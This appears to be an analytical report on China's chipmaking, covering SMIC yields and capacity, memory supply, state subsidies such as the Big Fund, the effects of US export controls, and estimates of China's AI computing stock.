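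Phone chips can tolerate a much higher defect density than data centre processors because they are smaller. The Kirin 9030 measures about 1.4 square centimetres, so a process with 0.3 defects per square centimetre would still yield 66 percent working chips. This helps explain why TechInsights, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), accepts N+3 as a production-quality process for phones but expects low yields to rule it out for data centre processors.

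Designers can lose fewer chips to defects by making the dies smaller. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to improve yield, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC and the 950 will depend much more on SMIC. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the change would raise yield from 14 to 30 percent. Companies can also switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. Nvidia enables at most 132 of the H100's 144 processing blocks, so the simple formula underestimates yield for chips with spare parts.

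The yields reported for SMIC are poorly sourced. Two bank estimates from 2025 put the yield of Huawei's AI chips at around 30 percent. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) took the first, by an analyst at Mizuho, from another news site. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took the second, by Morgan Stanley, from a snippet posted on social media. For a die of 665 square millimetres, a 30 percent yield would mean about 0.18 defects per square centimetre, which is believable but unconfirmed.

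Yield claims for SMIC's "5nm" process vary even more. Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster* reports one tipster's figure of 60 to 70 percent and another tipster's view that the first had made it up. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* gives about 20 percent. Both figures could be true of the same process if one referred to a phone chip and the other to a large AI die.

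An essay arguing for tighter controls, published by the Asia Society, says SMIC's 5nm-class process is 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. It gives no source for either number. If the extra cost is per wafer, a working SMIC die would cost more than four times as much as a TSMC one. If it is per working die, SMIC's wafers would have to be far cheaper than TSMC's, which is unlikely because SMIC's process has so many extra steps.

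### Factory space and memory

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even at a yield of 30 percent, a tenth of the 2026 capacity would produce about 1.7 million 910C-sized dies a year, enough for some 860,000 chips at two dies each.

Huawei has to share that capacity with other chipmakers, and its own phones use some of it. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of factory space a more immediate obstacle than chip design. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That figure also covers older nodes, so it is only indirect evidence of a shortage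 at 7nm. In the third quarter, Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue, as Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

SMIC may not remain the only supplier. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, because the government told it to. Huawei is also building fabs, and The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a 2025 forecast that these fabs could match SMIC's capacity by 2026. A new fab can take a long time to reach good yields, even with a licensed process.

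High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be a tighter limit than processors. Podcast Pipeline's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) summarises a SemiAnalysis projection that CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about a third of the chips in the example above. Huawei would have to get the rest of the memory from stockpiles, smuggling or other Chinese production.

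TrendForce reports that the company has since announced its own HBM for the Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI lists one version, due in the last quarter of 2026, with 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. These specifications are close to those of Nvidia's H200, but they don't show how many HBM stacks Chinese plants can make.

CXMT's ordinary memory gives some idea of how advanced its manufacturing is. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory chips in some Kirin 9030 phones and Samsung chips in others. The CXMT chips were packaged in late 2025 and roughly matched a generation that foreign competitors introduced around 2019. In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production of its next generation (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because one bad die can spoil a whole stack.

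### Chinese lithography and other tools

The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, as an alternative to ASML's. That December, Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

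Besides EUV light, a production machine needs extremely accurate mirrors, precise alignment and the reliability to run almost continuously. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team may need less time because it knows that the approach works and can study existing machines. But even if it produces a working chip in 2028, SMIC might still be unable to use EUV for large orders that year.

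Chinese companies have made more progress with other equipment. In the state-run Global Times, Ma describes a new etching process from the toolmaker Naura for future memory chips, and quotes an industry expert who says China has begun to catch up in most areas. The economist Liu Gang, quoted in the same article, accepts that advanced manufacturing still lags. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) lists lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced nodes as the remaining gaps.

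China's existing fabs still rely on foreign supplies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reported in 2025 that SMIC and CXMT had received foreign tools worth tens of billions of dollars and continued to import chemicals and materials that only one supplier makes. SMIC's current output therefore depends partly on imports that the export controls allowed, and does not show what it could make with Chinese tools alone.

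### If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines

Teardowns show what Chinese plants can make under export controls, but judging the controls' effect also requires an estimate of what the industry would have looked like without them. Miller attempts one in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In his scenario without the controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and bought many more, with increased government support. It would then have overtaken Samsung and Intel in advanced AI chips and become a close second to TSMC, while Western companies would have invested less because they expected Chinese competition to push down profits.

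China's record with older chips supports part of this. Chinese companies could buy most of the machines they needed to make them, and with state support they built factories on a scale that put pressure on foreign competitors. Hsiao notes that by 2026 they were running those factories at full capacity and earning money.

However, Samsung and Intel have both had EUV machines for years, and far more experience than SMIC had in 2019, and Samsung is still only a distant second among foundries. A company could therefore take second place while being weaker than Miller's phrase suggests, but to be a close second, SMIC would have to do something that neither Samsung nor Intel has managed.

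Miller's scenario also depends on which other restrictions are removed. Until late 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5nm process. If the United States had never restricted Huawei, it would probably have kept sending its best designs to Taiwan, and SMIC would have had EUV machines but few demanding customers to learn from. The controls cut SMIC off from tools but also led Huawei to place its orders there. SMIC would have done best if it could have bought EUV machines while TSMC was still barred from serving Huawei.

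A more modest estimate assumes that SMIC would have stayed three to four years behind TSMC, as it was with its first 7nm chips. It would then have made 5nm chips in 2023 or 2024 and 3nm chips in 2025 or 2026. In autumn 2026 it still had not matched the density of TSMC's 5nm process of 2020. On this assumption, the controls had set SMIC back by at least two to three years. The estimate covers all the restrictions on SMIC's equipment, not just those on EUV, and would be too high if SMIC would have run into the same trouble as Samsung and Intel even without the controls.

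## Budgets and accounts of Chinese state investment since 2014

In June 2014 the Chinese government published national guidelines for building up its chip industry. Officials saw dependence on imported chips as a risk to information security and industrial competitiveness (Ito 2022). They set up a leading group to direct the policy, founded a national investment fund and encouraged local governments to start similar ones. Attempts to catch up with foreign chipmakers in the 1990s had achieved little. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019) describes the plans since 2014 as China's most ambitious and best funded to date.

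China's state spending on chips since 2014 is hard to measure because most of the money has gone into shares, loans and tax relief instead of grants.

### The Big Fund

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a national fund usually called the Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies. Each of its three phases is a separate company with its own shareholders.

| Phase | Founded | Capital in yuan | Finance Ministry's share | Where the money went |
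|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2014 | 138.7 billion | 36% | 23 companies by May 2018: manufacturing 67%, design 17%, packaging and testing 10%, equipment and materials 6% |
| Two | 2019 | About 204 billion | 11% | 79 billion yuan in 38 companies by March 2022: design 10%, equipment and materials 10%, packaging and testing 2.6%, the rest probably mostly manufacturing |
| Three | 2024 | 344 billion | 17% | Partly sub-funds, so the final recipients are harder to trace |

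The breakdown for the first two phases comes from Ebrahimi, who writes on Chinese chip policy in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Ebrahimi gives a slightly lower figure for phase two, 201 billion yuan. TechNode (2024) reported that phase three had been registered with 19 shareholders. At the exchange rate of May 2024, the three phases add up to about $95 billion.

The state provided nearly 98 percent of the money in phase one, according to the OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies*. The Finance Ministry contributed 36 percent, China Development Bank 22 percent and the state tobacco company 11 percent. Most of the rest came from China Mobile and from investment companies owned by the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan.

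State banks have a larger role in phase three. China Construction Bank promised 21.5 billion yuan for a 6.25 percent stake but has ten years to pay, according to Caixin Global (2024). The fund therefore did not have all of its promised 344 billion yuan to spend in 2024.

The fund buys shares in a company, waits for it to grow or list on a stock exchange, and then sells. Chinese officials told the World Trade Organization in 2018 that it was a private equity fund meant to deliver profits for its shareholders. Its official target is a return of 5 percent. But the economist Barry Naughton, whom the OECD cites, reports that according to industry sources it also has a "strategic" sub-fund with a target return of zero. At 5 percent a year, 10 billion yuan grows to 16.3 billion in ten years. A company that gets 10 billion yuan from the strategic sub-fund and returns only that amount after ten years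 has in effect received a benefit of 6.3 billion yuan.

### Support outside the fund

Local governments often invest in the same factories as the Big Fund. Shanghai Huali, a chip plant in the Hua Hong group, received $1.8 billion from the Big Fund and $316 million from the Shanghai government, and TechNode (2019) reports that the state owned 95 percent of its equity. *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022) traces the owners of an SMIC factory in Beijing through several layers of investment companies to the Finance Ministry, the city government, China Mobile and China Tobacco.

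Chinese state banks lend to chipmakers at below-market rates. Between 2014 and 2018, the three largest recipients of these loans in the OECD's sample were all Chinese, led by the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup with $3.14 billion. The largest non-Chinese recipient of below-market loans, SK Hynix, had $34 million. Local governments also provide cheap land, but the OECD left it out of its estimates because there is too little data.

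Tax relief grows with a company's profits, so it helps established chipmakers more than struggling ones. Since 2020, companies that make chips at 28nm or below have been eligible for a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax. Equipment makers get most of their help in other ways. Ebrahimi estimates that government investors put $1.78 billion of equity into Chinese toolmakers in 2023, and that grants and tax credits together came to $0.5 billion.

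Chip companies have also raised large sums on the stock market. SMIC's Shanghai listing in 2020 brought in about 53 billion yuan, and the AI chip designer Moore Threads raised about 8 billion in December 2025. Much of this is private money, so estimates of state support usually leave it out. But the government influences which companies may list and how quickly, and state funds often buy some of the shares.

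In 2025 the government announced a national venture capital fund of $138 billion. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified before a US House committee, names robotics as one of the fund's main targets, so not all of it is for chips. China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against foreign technology restrictions, particularly in semiconductors. Provinces have their own plans. In January 2026, Zhejiang set a goal of designing and making chips and equipment at 7nm to 3nm within five years. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some local governments had halved electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese AI chips. This support does not appear in chipmakers' accounts.

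### Why the totals disagree

Journalists and officials most often cite a figure of about $150 billion. *Made in China 2025* (2025), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says state-led investment had passed that level by 2024. Kennedy's CSIS report *The Power of Innovation* (2026) uses an estimate of $142 billion for 2014 to 2023, which Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* attributes to Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). An earlier Tom's Hardware article counted only direct subsidies and gave $1.75 billion for a single year. The SIA's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) added up national and local funds.

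| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75 billion | 2022 | Direct subsidies | Tom's Hardware |
| $73 billion | Up to 2021 | National and local chip funds | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| $95 billion | 2014–2024 | Registered capital of the Big Fund's three phases | Calculated above |
| $142 billion | 2014–2023 | Support for the whole supply chain | Kennedy |
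| Over $150 billion | Up to 2024 | State-led investment | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| "Hundreds of billions" | Since 2014 | Not specified | Asia Society |

Much of the difference between estimates depends on whether they count the state's share purchases as a subsidy. If the state pays a fair price for a stake and later sells it at a profit, counting the full purchase price greatly exaggerates the subsidy. Leaving share purchases out is also misleading, because few private investors would have financed some of these factories on the same terms.

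Counting pledges also inflates the totals. By March 2022, more than two years after its founding, phase two had announced investments worth less than 40 percent of its capital.

Other estimates count the same money twice. Suppose the Big Fund puts $1 billion into a Shanghai fund, which adds $2 billion of its own and invests all $3 billion in a factory. Adding the two funds' investments gives $4 billion, but the factory has received $3 billion. The SIA reports $39 billion of national investment and $25 billion in local funds, but gives the total as $73 billion instead of $64 billion. It then mentions over $50 billion more in grants, loans and equity investments, although buying equity is what the funds do.

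Dollar estimates of Chinese spending also depend on the currency conversion. CSIS's *Red Ink* estimated Chinese industrial policy spending for all industries in 2019 at $248 billion using market exchange rates and $407 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China. The adjusted conversion is better for measuring spending on construction and salaries, while market rates are better for imported machines, which Chinese chipmakers buy at world prices.

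Estimates for recent years may be less reliable than those for the 2010s. The OECD reports that many Chinese companies used to list each government grant in their accounts but now give only a single total, and that the accounts of large unlisted state companies are increasingly hard to get.

### Measuring finance below market rates

The OECD avoids part of the problem by estimating the benefit to each company instead of adding up the money that funds and banks hand over. In simplified form, its two calculations for finance are

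benefit of a cheap loan = loan × (market interest rate − rate actually paid)

benefit of patient shareholders = state's equity × (return private investors would demand − actual return)

For example, if a company borrows $1 billion at 4 percent when a private bank would charge 7, the benefit is $30 million a year. If the state also holds $1 billion of its shares, and the company earns a 2 percent return when investors would normally demand 10, the benefit is another $80 million. The OECD's method puts support for that year at $110 million, plus any grants and tax relief, whereas adding the full value of the loan and the shares would give $2 billion.

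The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* applied this approach to 21 large chip companies and found over $50 billion of support between 2014 and 2018. That total includes Samsung, Intel and TSMC, so it is not an estimate for China. Chinese companies received 86 percent of the support provided through below-market equity. SMIC's total support exceeded 40 percent of its revenue, while its grants and tax relief came to almost 7 percent of revenue, so a study that ignored equity and loans would miss most of what SMIC received.

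The calculation for loans is fairly reliable because interest rates and credit ratings are observable. The calculation for equity is less reliable because a new chip factory can lose money for years, and private investors sometimes accept that. A low return therefore doesn't prove that the state offered better terms than a private investor would have. The OECD looks for returns that stay low for a long time, but it still has to choose a benchmark to compare them with.

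Newer OECD data cover grants, tax relief and cheap loans, but not yet equity. By this narrower measure, support reached nearly 10 percent of Chinese chip companies' revenue in 2021 and 2022. The average for chip companies worldwide between 2005 and 2024 was just over 2 percent. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that support has grown in most regions since 2020, so China now stands out only for the size of its subsidies relative to sales.

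### Beside the CHIPS Act and TSMC

Kennedy compares $142 billion for China with $39 billion for the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The US figure matches the manufacturing incentives in the CHIPS Act, most of which the government had not paid out by 2023. The US figure excludes the Act's uncapped tax credit, and the Chinese figure excludes phase three of the Big Fund.

The Big Fund's three phases are worth $95 billion at 2024 exchange rates, compared with $52 billion for the CHIPS Act. TSMC spent about $30 billion on factories and equipment in 2024. At that rate, it would match all three phases of the Big Fund in little more than three years. Kennedy's estimate works out at $14 billion a year for the whole Chinese supply chain, from design software to packaging, which is less than half of what TSMC spent. Chinese support is very large for a subsidy but modest compared with the investment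 budget of TSMC, which SMIC is trying to catch. SMIC also invests its own revenue and private capital, so subsidies are only part of its budget.

### Results against targets

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes China's best-known target as making 70 percent of its own chips by the end of 2025. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, however, the 70 percent applied to basic components and materials across the economy, while a semi-official roadmap for chips set a target of 50 percent by 2020. China missed both targets, as it was only 16.6 percent self-sufficient in chips in 2020 and about 30 percent in 2025.

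A country's self-sufficiency rate in chips depends on whose factories are counted. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16 percent of the chips that China bought in 2020, but that Chinese-owned companies made only about 6 percent. Plants in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix made the other 10 percent or so. The rate can also vary widely depending on whether chips are measured by number or by value. If a country buys 100 chips at $1 each and one processor at $100, and makes only the $1 chips itself, it is 99 percent self-sufficient by number but 50 percent by value.

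The results for equipment are even less clear. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concludes that China missed a goal of 50 percent by 2020, as the domestic share was 16 percent in late 2024. CSIS concludes that China exceeded a goal of 30 percent, with a share that rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. The two are evidently measuring different things. For machines that make chips at 20nm to 14nm, Chinese suppliers met only 9.6 percent of domestic demand in 2023. CSIS thinks the recent gains probably came mainly from equipment for older nodes.

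China has been much more successful with older chips. Its share of world capacity for logic chips at 28nm and above rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry, has moved into AI-related products to escape Chinese competition. Huawei now uses CXMT's memory in some of its best phones, although an analyst quoted by TechNode in 2019 expected CXMT and Yangtze Memory, another Chinese memory maker, to have an extremely hard time gaining market share.

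SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Ma reports, and its net profit rose 123 percent from a year earlier. Its revenue was about a thirteenth of TSMC's in the second quarter. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the unexpectedly strong sales to AI-related demand for power, memory and controller chips, so the results don't show that SMIC is making many AI processors. China's chip exports more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, to $341 billion, but customs figures include chips made in foreign-owned factories.

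Kennedy calls the chip programme a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge. Chinese companies account for 4.5 percent of world chip sales and spend 9.2 percent of their revenue on research and development, while American companies account for more than 50 percent of sales and spend 17.7 percent of revenue. These are fair measures of how far China is from leading the industry, but they understate its progress towards supplying itself. A factory that replaces imported car chips contributes to that progress even if it never sells abroad.

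### Failed projects and corruption

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, founded in 2017, planned to invest 128 billion yuan, almost as much as the Big Fund's first phase. It hired a former head of research at TSMC and bought a DUV machine from ASML, then mortgaged the machine to a bank when it ran short of money. The local government took over in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff the next year without having produced any chips for sale.

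Tsinghua Unigroup borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond in November 2020. A court supervised its restructuring, and in 2025 another court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. Although the state lost money on Unigroup, Yangtze Memory, which Unigroup had helped to found, survived and became China's leading maker of flash memory.

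In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained the head of the Big Fund, Ding Wenwu, and several people from the company that managed its investments. Che notes in the South China Morning Post that the government founded phase three despite the detentions. Fortune (2024) suggests that the successes of some local chipmakers and American pressure may have encouraged the government to invest even more.

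Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much money was wasted. Any large investment fund backs some failures, and the most spectacular failures are poor evidence of how the average project performed.

### Whether the subsidies worked

The OECD has the largest international dataset on subsidies to individual companies. The OECD's summary attributes almost 60 percent of the global market share that Chinese companies gained between 2005 and 2023 to subsidies, compared with 22 percent for growing companies in general. These figures cover 15 industries, including steel, ships and solar panels, and the chip industry may differ. A company can gain market share by selling at a loss, so a larger share does not show that it became more efficient.

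Branstetter, Li and Ren examined companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018 in *Picking Winners?* (2022). Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, which then fell further behind. Even subsidies meant for research or better equipment did not raise productivity growth. The OECD also finds that companies with at least 50 percent state ownership are less productive than those with little or none. Preliminary estimates suggest that this is due to the subsidies, not to state ownership itself.

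Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), modelled how foundries become more efficient as they produce more. They found this effect, but it was smaller than people commonly believe, and much of the benefit spreads across borders through customers and suppliers. If they are right, subsidising volume alone won't give China high yields, and a foundry cut off from foreign customers and technology loses an important source of learning. They also found that China's support was not exceptional for the size of its market.

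Chinese economists dispute the OECD's conclusions. Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* presents research by the China Finance 40 Forum, a Beijing think tank, on 5,300 listed companies. The OECD's dataset has 525 companies, 147 of them Chinese. The larger sample gives a better picture of Chinese industry as a whole, but the OECD chose large producers because they matter most in world markets.

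### Whether the controls backfired

Many critics of export controls argue that the controls gave China the chip industry its own planners had failed to build. The CSIS paper *China's Localization Drive* makes this case, and another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, argues against it. The easiest way to test the argument is to compare what happened before and after the restrictions of 2019 and 2022.

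| | Before 2019 | 2019 to 2022 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Big Fund capital, in yuan | 138.7 billion | About 204 billion | 344 billion |
| Investment in Chinese toolmakers, state and private | No comparable figure | $6.27 billion in 2021, $1.57 billion in 2022 | $2.86 billion in 2023 |
| Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sold in China | 10–15% | 10–15% | 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 |
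| Chinese suppliers' share of AI chips sold in China | No comparable figure | Under 10% in 2020 | 41% in 2025 |

China's goal of self-sufficiency is older than the export controls. It appears in a national science plan of 2006, and the Big Fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* also points out that Naura, another toolmaker, received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, before the controls of October 2022. That example is weaker evidence, because the United States had already restricted Huawei and SMIC by 2021.

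The budgets provide only weak evidence for the critics' view that the controls made the state spend more, even though the Big Fund has grown. Officials were already trying to raise up to 200 billion yuan for phase two in early 2018, before the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts that April. Phase three is much larger, but spread evenly over ten years, it would provide about 34 billion yuan a year. Phase one spent most of its capital in under four years, or up to 38 billion a year. Investment in toolmakers fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023. Ebrahimi attributes the drop in 2022 mainly to the cost of China's pandemic lockdowns. His figures leave out SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei, and end before phase three.

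Chinese toolmakers had state support from 2014 on, but their market share hardly moved until 2021, and then more than doubled. CSIS attributes the rise to Chinese chipmakers' fear of losing access to foreign machines. The chipmakers had preferred the better foreign machines despite official pressure, but then began buying inferior Chinese ones as insurance. These purchases gave the toolmakers revenue and experience in working factories, which subsidies cannot easily replace.

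China was the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment and its largest importer in 2023, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2024). Total equipment sales in China grew from about $30 billion in 2021 to $50 billion in 2024, enough that foreign toolmakers did not lose sales overall. If Chinese suppliers' share of the market rose from an eighth to a quarter over that period, foreign sales rose from about $26 billion to $37 billion. Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling foreign machines while trying out domestic ones.

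The rise in Chinese AI chips' market share is harder to interpret, because import controls raise it even if Chinese companies make no more chips. If Chinese companies sell 10 chips and foreign companies sell 90, and the government then blocks 76 of the foreign chips, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 42 percent. Chinese companies have also increased their output, but the size of that increase can't be calculated from market share alone.

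Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. According to the Asia Society essay mentioned earlier, switching to domestic suppliers hurt Chinese companies because they had to use inferior products during a critical period. Both can be right, since a Chinese toolmaker gains when SMIC has to buy its machine, even if SMIC makes fewer or worse chips with it. The controls would have backfired in the strongest sense only if China ended up with better chips than it would have had without them. That has not happened at SMIC, which is probably at least two to three years behind where it would have been with EUV machines.

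Critics reply that it is too early to judge. A Chinese machine that is barely adequate today may be competitive in 2030, and customers who have adapted their production to it may not switch back. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times in November 2026 that substitution would continue whether the United States tightened or relaxed its controls.

The H200 is a partial test of whether selling chips to China would have kept it dependent on Nvidia. The United States approved the chip's sale to China in December 2025. In April 2026, American officials confirmed that Nvidia had not sold one there because the Chinese government would not let companies buy it, according to Kumar and Sahu's *From Chips to LLMs*. Supporters of the controls can conclude that sales would not have kept China dependent. Critics can reply that China bought Nvidia's chips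 willingly until the United States restricted them. The refusal came after seven years of American restrictions, so it can't show what the Chinese government would have done without them.

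## Chip counts and the size of China's computing stock

Around the end of 2025, Chinese AI developers could use about as much computing power as 2.8 million H100s provide, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The world had about 20 million H100e at the time, so China's share was 14 percent. The estimate has four parts:

| Source of chips | Median estimate in H100e | Range | Basis |
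|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company accounts and sales data |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and sales data |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | Simulation based on known cases |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres |

The range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than half of the median comes from smuggled and rented chips, which are the hardest to observe.

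### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest part of China's computing stock to count because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines these accounts with company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. ChinaTalk takes its import figures largely from Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Number sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
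| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 35,500 | 22,000 |

A third of this computing power comes from the A800 and H800, although Nvidia could sell them for only about a year. Almost half comes from the H20. Measured by memory bandwidth, China's H20s match about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their H100e figure, so the total greatly understates how useful they are for running models. The AMD figure is probably too high because it is based on a rating of 0.66 H100e for one of the company's chips, more than twice what the 2023 limits allowed. Correcting it would lower the total by only a few percent.

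Exports of the H200 could have added much more to China's total. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026. Each counts as one H100e, so they would have more than doubled China's stock. But Nvidia had sold none there by April. In May the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. The news site Forkast reports that the deals then stalled because the Chinese government had not cleared them. The number of H200s that have arrived since is not publicly known.

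McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, probably to get better chips. The later hold-up of the H200 makes his explanation less convincing.

Nvidia still sells other chips in China. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), IDC put the company's share of the Chinese market at 34 percent in the first half of 2026. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a second-hand summary of the IDC figures, puts Nvidia's shipments at 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. That total combines all models, so it isn't evidence that any H200s arrived. Many of the chips may be weaker ones that need no licence.

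### Chips designed in China

Huawei accounts for 78 percent of the computing power from Chinese designs. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Alibaba's chip company T-Head has sold the most chips after Huawei, about 470,000, but their combined computing power is only 70,500 H100 equivalents. Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several smaller companies make up the rest.

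These ratings are based on chip specifications, which put the 910C at 0.77 H100e. If it actually delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the 650,000 910Cs in the count equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

The chips are designed in China, but many contain dies made abroad. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, despite the American ban. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo. The two figures are compatible. At $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies of the 910C's size, for a total of about 4 million, of which two to three million would work at a yield of 50 to 75 percent.

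That is enough for nearly every Ascend in the count. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei sold 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs up to March 2026. The 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two, so Huawei needed about 2.4 million dies, plus spares for those ruined in packaging. SMIC probably made some of them, but McGuire thinks it may have made few or none. Ascend sales up to early 2026 are therefore poor evidence of how many AI processors Chinese factories can make.

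### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 have risen a great deal. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei alone. McGuire used 400,000 in his main scenario and 800,000 in one he considered very aggressive. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. According to IDC, Huawei's shipments grew from just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

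The comparison with Nvidia has hardly changed, because Nvidia's output is so much larger.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, main scenario | 1 million | 6.75 million | About 2% |
| McGuire, aggressive scenario | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips add up to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its newest chip does about a seventh as much computation as Nvidia's B300. Across Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share is at most 6 percent.

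Epoch AI based its figure on how many chips Huawei could supply with memory. It expects 750,000 to use slower memory instead of HBM, 430,000 to use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and 80,000 to use HBM smuggled in 2026. Only 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. The Wall Street Journal reported the same total of 1.5 million from Huawei's own plans, which makes the estimate more credible.

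In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next Ascend chips. It now aims to increase performance sevenfold over two generations, whereas it had planned to double performance with each generation, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Part of the gain comes from designing the chips for numbers with fewer bits, so a count based on 8-bit operations may not capture all of it. The new schedule has little effect on Huawei's output in 2026, which Somala and Bye still put at a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

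Huawei's position looks much stronger inside China. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of China's AI chip market. Both comparisons can be accurate, because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere and can't offer its best ones in China.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines separate estimates of how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many were on sale in China.

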